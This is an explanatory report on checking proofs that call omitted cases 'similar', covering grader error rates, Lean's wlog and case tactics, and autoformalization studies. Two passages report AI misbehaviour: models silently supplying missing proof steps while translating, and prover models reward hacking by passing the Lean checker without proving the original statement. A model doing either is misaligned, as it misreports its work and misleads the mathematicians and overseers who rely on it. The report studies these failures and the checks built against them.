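A grader using any of these methods can reject a sound claim of analogy, and the risk of rejecting a valid proof grows with the number of such claims. If a grader wrongly rejects 4% of sound claims, independently, a valid proof with five of them has about an 18% chance of rejection. Long proofs with many symmetric cases would be wrongly rejected most often, although the shorthand saves the most reading in those proofs.

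This loss can go unnoticed if we count only the proofs that an expert has to read. Suppose again that one candidate in ten is valid, and that a very suspicious grader rejects 95% of the invalid proofs and half of the valid ones. The expert then reads only 1.9 proofs for each valid one, half as many as with OSVerify's Putnam figures. But half of the valid proofs never reach the expert, which a limit on false rejections would prevent.

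False rejections also affect how models write. If a grader rejects every "by symmetry", the safe response is to write out all six orders of three variables, even when the arguments differ only in their letters. The proof becomes longer and harder to read, and a mistake in one of the six copies becomes easier to miss. A model trained under such a grader would also have no reason to learn which analogies are sound.

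A grader can save work by asking for the exact substitution before rejecting a proof, and asking for a full expansion only if the author can't supply the substitution. It also needs a third verdict, besides accept and reject, for proofs whose omitted cases are still open. Sun's method has this status for single steps, but the status becomes a rejection when the model stops making progress, so a sound proof that the model cannot expand gets the same verdict as a false one.

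## What does formal proof checking settle?

Lean has no equivalent of "the remaining cases are analogous". When a formal proof splits into cases, each case becomes a goal, meaning a statement that still needs a proof. Lean rejects the proof if any goal remains open, even if a comment says the case is similar to one already proved.

Lean's manual, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, demonstrates this with the `cases` command. Given the assumption "p or q", the command replaces the current goal with two, one with p as an assumption and one with q. If the writer ends the block for one case before proving its goal, Lean reports an error there. The more flexible `match` command also requires each branch to prove its own goal completely, according to Lean's language reference. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without a proof, but it triggers a warning.

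The cases must also cover every possibility. Before Harrison could split a proof into cases by the order of three real numbers, the proof assistant had to prove that at least one of the six orders always holds.

### Proving the reduction

A formal proof can still let one case stand for the others. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, includes a tactic (a command for building proofs) called `wlog`. The writer names an assumption P, and the tactic creates two goals: prove the original statement assuming P (the worked case), and prove it assuming P is false (the omitted case). In the omitted case, the writer may use the result of the worked case but has to show how it applies.

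This is how it looks for the statement that x + y = max(x, y) + min(x, y):

```lean
theorem sum_eq (x y : ℝ) : x + y = max x y + min x y := by
  wlog h : y ≤ x generalizing x y
  · have swapped := this y x (not_le.mp h).le
    rw [add_comm x y, max_comm x y, min_comm x y]
    exact swapped
  · rw [max_eq_left h, min_eq_right h]
```

- The `theorem` line states the claim for all real numbers x and y.
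- The `wlog` line chooses y ≤ x as the worked case. The words `generalizing x y` make the worked case available for every pair of numbers, not just for x and y in their original order.
- The line with `have` begins the omitted case, where h says that y ≤ x is false. The name `this` refers to the worked case. The line applies it to y and x in swapped order, and `(not_le.mp h).le` supplies the proof that x ≤ y. The result is y + x = max(y, x) + min(y, x).
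- The first `rw` line rewrites the goal in the same form, using the facts that order doesn't matter in a sum, a maximum or a minimum.
- The `exact` line closes the omitted case, because the goal now matches the swapped statement.
- The last line proves the worked case by replacing the maximum with x and the minimum with y.

With the false statement max(x, y) − min(x, y) = x − y, the proof of the worked case still succeeds. But in the omitted case, the statement with x and y swapped no longer matches the goal, so the goal stays open and Lean reports an error.

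An earlier version of mathlib's `wlog` tactic, documented on the page *tactic.wlog*, had separate goals for the worked case and for the claims that the cases cover every possibility and that the statement still holds after each relabelling.

Harrison's 2009 paper worked out this kind of reasoning for HOL Light, an older proof assistant. To prove Schur's inequality, Harrison applies the general theorem about three numbers, which leaves two goals. The first is to prove the inequality for a ≤ b ≤ c. The second, the symmetry goal, is to prove that if the inequality holds for a, b and c, it still holds after swapping a with b, or b with c. HOL Light proves the symmetry goal automatically, because the swaps only reorder sums and products. For the false cyclic inequality, a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca², the symmetry goal would be false.

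Proving symmetry can take far more work in geometry. Harrison quotes Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred lemmas in one project to show that the symmetries preserved all the relevant structures. Harrison therefore built tactics that use a stored list of facts, for example that sliding a whole figure leaves its angles unchanged. If a theorem uses a concept the list doesn't cover, the tactic leaves the symmetry as another goal to prove.

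### Running one script on every case

Lean can also test the looser kind of analogy, where the same argument works for each case without a symmetry between them. When a writer joins two tactics with `<;>`, Lean runs the second on every goal the first creates.

*Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a school competition. If a, m and c are non-negative integers with a + m + c = 12, then amc + am + mc + ac is at most 112. The usual proof uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The Lean proof instead runs one simplification command on all 13³ = 2,197 combinations of values from 0 to 12. Only 91 of these add up to 12, and the command dismisses the rest because they contradict the assumption. Lean would have rejected the proof if the command had failed on any combination.

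The same construction exposes a false analogy. In the n⁴ + 4ⁿ proof, if a writer runs the script for even n on both parities, it proves the even case and fails on the odd one.

Some scripts need new variable names before they fit another case. mathlib's *tactic.swap_var* describes a tactic that swaps two names so one script can close both cases. Harrison considers a script that takes the order of the variables as an input and runs six times, but objects that this is clumsy, inefficient and unlike the original proof. For the false cyclic inequality, such a script would leave three of the six goals open.

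A script that proves every case is weaker evidence that the cases are analogous if it includes a search command. The search may find unrelated proofs for different cases, and Lean accepts them all.

### A true theorem with a faulty argument

A formal proof establishes the theorem, wherever the argument came from. But someone has to translate a prose proof before Lean can check it, and the translation can hide an error. A translator who reaches "the odd case is similar" can supply Sophie Germain's identity, and Lean will accept the result even though the analogy was false. Using `wlog` doesn't prevent this, because the translator can assume that n is even and then prove the odd case with the identity, without using the even case.

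Before translating a proof into Lean, Wang and colleagues replace words like "similarly" with explicit steps, and they regenerate proofs that lack rigour altogether. This suits their aim of getting more proofs through Lean, but it wouldn't work as a check of the original proof.

Models also repair proofs without being asked. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made 2,637 small edits to problems and their proofs, then had seven models translate the results into Lean. One kind of edit deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion, leaving the same gap as a claim that a case is analogous. A faithful translation would leave that step unproved or assume it.

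Most translations supplied an argument instead. The models did so in 57% to 86% of the outputs that the judge could classify on miniF2F, a set of competition and course problems, and in 40% to 72% on MATH-500, another problem set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only general-purpose model in the test, filled the gap 79% of the time on miniF2F and 64% on MATH-500. The smallest model left gaps visible most often, but about two-thirds of the outputs that did so had an empty proof body, probably because the model failed to write a proof at all.

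Gui and colleagues counted these outputs whether or not Lean accepted them. The figures therefore measure how readily models fill gaps, but not how often the result was a valid formal proof that concealed a gap. The prompts also asked for code that compiles, which discourages leaving gaps. A prompt that encourages keeping them might produce more faithful translations.

### Translating the argument sentence by sentence

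*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes Pistis, a system designed to formalise a proof's argument as well as its theorem. Pistis divides the proof into single assertions and gives each one its own formal step, in the original order. Each step must also use the results that the prose cites for it. A person or a model checks the translation of each sentence, and Claude Opus 4.8 then searches for the missing details. If Pistis cannot prove a step, it can look for a counterexample.

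Euclid's proposition that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides shows why this matters. Euclid supposes that the sides AB and AC are unequal and writes, "Let AB be greater", without mentioning the case where AC is greater. Mao and colleagues compare three formal proofs:

- One reflects the triangle onto itself and ignores Euclid's argument completely.
- An earlier formalisation, LeanEuclid, proves both cases separately.
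- The Pistis version uses `wlog` and proves the symmetry that Euclid left unstated.

Lean accepts all three, but only the Pistis version checks Euclid's implicit claim that one case is enough. If the symmetry had been false, that version would have exposed the problem.

Mao and colleagues marked 52 defects across 92 propositions from the first three books of the *Elements*. Of these, 33 were steps that used an assumption the automatic tools could not justify, 17 were other kinds of gaps, and two were wrong citations in the modern edition. Pistis also refuted a model-written proof by showing that a supposed right angle was not one. The paper doesn't report how many of the defects were omitted cases.

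Fourteen reviewers who knew Lean compared some of Pistis's results with LeanEuclid's, without knowing which was which. For following the original steps, they gave Pistis an average of 4.52 and LeanEuclid 3.68. But faithfulness still depends on judgment, because Lean can't certify that a formal sentence means the same as the English one. The conditions that Pistis enforces are necessary but not sufficient, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that how large an omission must be to count as a gap is subjective.

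### Which theorem did Lean check?

The theorem itself can also be mistranslated. If the formal version of the false cyclic inequality assumes a ≥ b ≥ c, it becomes a true theorem, and Lean will accept the worked case as a complete proof. Another formal version might list the omitted case as an assumption. In both situations Lean is right to accept the proof, but the theorem proved is weaker than the one in the prose.

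Training can encourage models to exploit such differences. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a model to write Lean proofs and had to guard against reward hacking, in which code passes the checker without proving the original statement. The team added a check that compares the finished theorem with the original and looks for assumptions the model invented. It also used a second model to discard formal statements that changed the meaning of the problem. Replacing a lenient grader with Lean therefore removes the reward for writing "similarly", but the rest of the checking system still has to be protected against reward hacking.

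Rute (2025) told a Lean forum in December that misleading proofs of this sort had been rare so far. Rute also warned that each added axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The post regards Lean code as important evidence, but says that readers should first run some tests if a model wrote it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for the OpenAI papers. Lean itself had also had a soundness bug, an error in the checker that could let it accept a false proof. For omitted cases, the first thing to check is whether the formal statement covers every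 case in the original.

### What the large formalisations found

In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's November report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's day-by-day record shows about 2,100 proved theorems on the second day. One milestone that day was the case of Mazur's torsion theorem for points of order 19 on elliptic curves. Part of the proof was finding every rational point on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, so a proof for another order could not simply copy it.

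The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is larger still. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean, or nearly 2,900 lines for each original page.

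The project also found errors in the published proof. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), reports 34 major logical discrepancies. The best-documented one is in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. A 1986 proof by Walter relied on the claim that a certain operation never leads outside a given class of groups, but the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. According to the project's own page, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues' *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (2026), the formal proof avoids the problem by taking a different route. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) states that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

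This resembles an omitted case that needs its own argument, since a general claim failed for a group that the proof had not treated separately. But none of these accounts describes Walter dismissing the group as similar to the others. No documented example of a false sentence like "the other case is similar" has turned up in either formalisation. Such examples may exist among the smaller errors, but they would be easy to miss, because an agent that proves a true case may not record that the original argument didn't cover it.

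### When to formalise

Formalisation is a practical way to check whether a theorem is true when the statement is easy to translate and the library already contains the necessary concepts. Many competition problems meet both conditions. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* proved 97.1% of the miniF2F test problems with 72 attempts each. On the harder PutnamBench, it proved 41.5% with up to 220 attempts, while another system, Seed-Prover 1.5, proved 87.9%. A failed attempt is weak evidence against a theorem, because a stronger model might succeed.

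A grader can also formalise only the claim of analogy by proving the omitted case from the worked one with `wlog`, leaving the worked case as `sorry`, and checking that the proof really uses the worked case. In the Lean forum thread *WLOG syntax confusion*, Haocheng Wang (2024) wanted to assume x ≤ y ≤ z in an inequality, but had left the symmetry goals as `sorry`. Johan Commelin replied that the sum was not fully symmetric, and outlined a script that takes this approach, using rotation to make x the smallest and leaving that case as `sorry`.

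The sum is in fact symmetric. Its terms are (x − y)(x − z)/(4x²) and the matching expressions for y and z, so swapping x and y exchanges two terms and leaves the third unchanged. Commelin's mistake was harmless because rotation works too, but it shows that a reader can misjudge a symmetry that Lean could check.

Natural-language grading is still necessary when the written argument itself is being judged, as in an exam, in training a model to write prose proofs, or in counting false analogies. It is also much cheaper. Mao and colleagues spent an average of $15.60 on proof search for each successful Euclid proposition, after translating its sentences. One run of the block-by-block check by Barkallah and colleagues cost about 17 cents on an olympiad-level proof. The comparison is rough because the problems and models differ, but when training requires grading thousands of proofs, Lean would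 be affordable for only some of them. The best candidates are proofs whose omitted cases are still in doubt after a prose check.
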